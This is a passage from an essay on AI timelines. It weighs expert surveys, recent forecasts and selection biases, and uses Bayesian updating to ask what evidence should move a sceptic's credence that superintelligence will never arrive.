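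### What AI researchers say

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. In autumn 2023, they were asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continued without major disruption. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

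Grace and colleagues asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. This is nearly the same question as the one about all tasks, but the 50% date was 2116, about 70 years later, and they don't know why. The form of the question also mattered. People who named a year for a given probability put the 50% date for all tasks 17 years away, while people who gave a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. A very late date in a survey like this may therefore owe as much to the wording as to doubt about AI.

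The survey can't be used to tell how many researchers believe in "never", because Grace and colleagues fitted each person's three answers with a gamma distribution, a smooth curve that always rises towards 100%. Someone who privately gave "never" a 30% chance would still be modelled as certain of eventual arrival. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both fitting the curves and combining them involve judgement calls.

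An older survey did let people answer "never". In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked 170 people (conference participants, members of a Greek AI society and highly cited researchers) by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Two people ticked "never" for 10%, seven for 50% and 28 for 90%.

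Anyone who ticked "never" for a 10% chance of human-level AI must have a credence above 0.9 that it will never arrive, so only about 1% of the respondents were close to the confidence the sceptic needs. About 4% thought "never" was more likely than not, and about 16% gave it more than a 0.1 chance. The survey is old and its sample was small. It also asked about human-level AI, and superintelligence is easier to deny, so more people might have ticked "never" for that.

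The nearest recent figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May 2026, the institute asked its panel how likely most of them were to agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. To qualify, a commercial system would have to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert said 80%. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, so the overall chance of it happening by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

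The other 20% covers arrival after 2100, systems that are too expensive, and a panel that can't agree, as well as "never", so it isn't a credence in "never" alone. But superintelligence is more demanding than what the institute asked about, and some people who expect human-level AI doubt that superintelligence would follow. In a 2016 survey that Thorstad cites, the median AI researcher gave only a 10% chance that it would follow within two years of human-level AI.

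### What a date can tell us about "never"

If someone gives superintelligence a 0.5 chance of arriving before 2028, her credence in "never" can be anything from 0 to 0.5. She might spread the other half over the following century, or she might think that if it hasn't come by 2028 it never will. So a timing forecast sets only an upper limit on "never." Even that limit can be unclear because, as AI Impacts points out, one person may "predict" the year when AI becomes more likely than not and another the year when it seems almost certain.

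The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published new forecasts on November 10, 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, although he requires the AI to be *greatly* better.

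Anyone who accepts even the lowest of those figures can give "never" a probability of at most 0.65, and so can't also be the firm sceptic. But the forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down much, though Lifland and colleagues think people urgently should. The forecasts are therefore mainly evidence about s, and provide little evidence about d.

Lifland and colleagues changed their minds because METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. They took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that much acceleration by November was less than 4% under even their most aggressive model. They say they don't know why the model was wrong. METR's estimate is also very rough, since METR wouldn't be surprised by any total speed-up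 between 1.3-fold and 3-fold.

Others moved in the same direction. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported that experts thought superintelligence might come as early as 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, writes that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects it by 2030, though the same round-up has a section headed "There Are Many Skeptics".

It is reasonable to be wary of forecasts that change this fast and rely on extrapolation. Thorstad gives the example of a well-known 1960 model of population growth, which fitted past data well and implied that the number of people on Earth would become infinite by 2026.

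But recent forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

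Even Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. However, most of the forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now.

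These errors were about how fast AI would progress. A researcher who expected AI to solve a Millennium problem in 2054 still thought it would happen, so Todd's results count against late dates much more than against "never". They should worry a sceptic only if she bases her "never" on the same view of AI that led to those dates.

### Who becomes an AI researcher

People who think AI has a great future are more likely to make a career of it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that this makes experts expect human-level AI too soon, perhaps by decades, and that the effect is stronger among people who work on general intelligence. The same process would leave sceptics underrepresented among experts. Suppose that a fifth of suitable graduates think superintelligence is impossible, and that they are half as likely as the others to go into AI. They would make up only 11%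 of the field.

Published forecasts are also skewed toward early dates. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people who write books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the rest probably won't. Someone who thinks AI will never arrive has even less reason to mention it.

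Surveys partly avoid this by asking everyone. The invitation to the 2023 survey went to about 20,000 researchers and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 15% took part, which is normal or good for a survey of this kind, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. But the survey still misses people who never entered the field.

There may also be pressure in the other direction. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) lists "Superintelligence is Impossible" among common objections to worrying about AI, and argues that researchers' salaries and reputations give them a reason to play down AI's dangers. Saying that superintelligence will never arrive is one way to do that. That incentive may explain why some people say it, but it has no bearing on whether they are right.

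If AI experts were badly over-optimistic, their past forecasts should have been too early. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* scored an earlier survey and found that experts had predicted six milestones too early and six too late. Todd found that experts' recent forecasts had been too late. Most of these forecasts were about particular tasks within a few years, so experts could still be biased about the distant future.

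Superforecasters are a better comparison, because nobody chose them for their enthusiasm about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that when experts and superforecasters disagree, experts tend to expect more progress. But the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance of general intelligence before 2100, so the tendency of AI enthusiasts to enter the field probably doesn't explain that figure.

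### Naming an observation

To find out whether evidence would affect the sceptic's numbers, someone could ask her now what she would have to see to change them, and ask the person who is confident in software the same question. Other people's opinions can't show whether her numbers depend on evidence.

Suppose the firm sceptic's test is whether, by 2036, a program spends a year in an unfamiliar job and learns to do it as well as a good employee. She thinks the chance of this is 0.05 if software will never suffice and 0.5 if it will. Her current odds that software will never suffice are 9 to 1. If a program succeeds, she should multiply those odds by 0.05/0.5, which makes them 0.9 to 1 and lowers s to 0.47. Her credence in "never" then falls from 79% to 44%. If no program succeeds by 2036, s rises to about 0.94 and "never" to 82%. The possible fall is much bigger than the possible rise because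 she already expects no program to succeed.

She might answer that only superintelligence itself would change her mind. That is a good answer if she has a proof, since nobody has to name an experiment that would make them doubt Wantzel's theorem. But a proof has premises, and she can still say which one she is least sure of and how people could test it. If she won't, she is refusing to answer the question.

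Landgrebe and Smith have made predictions that people can check. Language models have come very close to refuting their 2019 prediction about open-ended conversation, but the two men have kept their conclusion. Their newer prediction, that machines will fail on properly renewed tests, would be a better test if they said in advance which tests count as proper and how much a good result would change their minds.

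On the other side, the AI Futures Project has a good record of making predictions that could prove wrong. Its scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is full of dated predictions, and the group planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Their November forecast will also be easy to check. It was too optimistic if 2027 ends with no superhuman AI researcher and no deliberate slowdown.

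A miss like that would mostly support "not soon". The person who is confident in software has to name a different test for her view of "never". Unlike the sceptic's "never", which one superintelligence would refute, her "eventually" can't be refuted by any number of years without one.

She could name a long stall as evidence that would change her estimate. Suppose spending on AI keeps growing for ten years, but AI gets no better at work without checkable answers. Suppose also that she gives this a 0.8 chance of happening if software will never suffice and a 0.1 chance if it will. Seeing it should then raise her s from 0.05 to 0.30, and her credence in "never" from 12% to 24%. She would still expect superintelligence, which is defensible. But if she says that even fifty such years wouldn't change her mind, she is the one who isn't answering the question.
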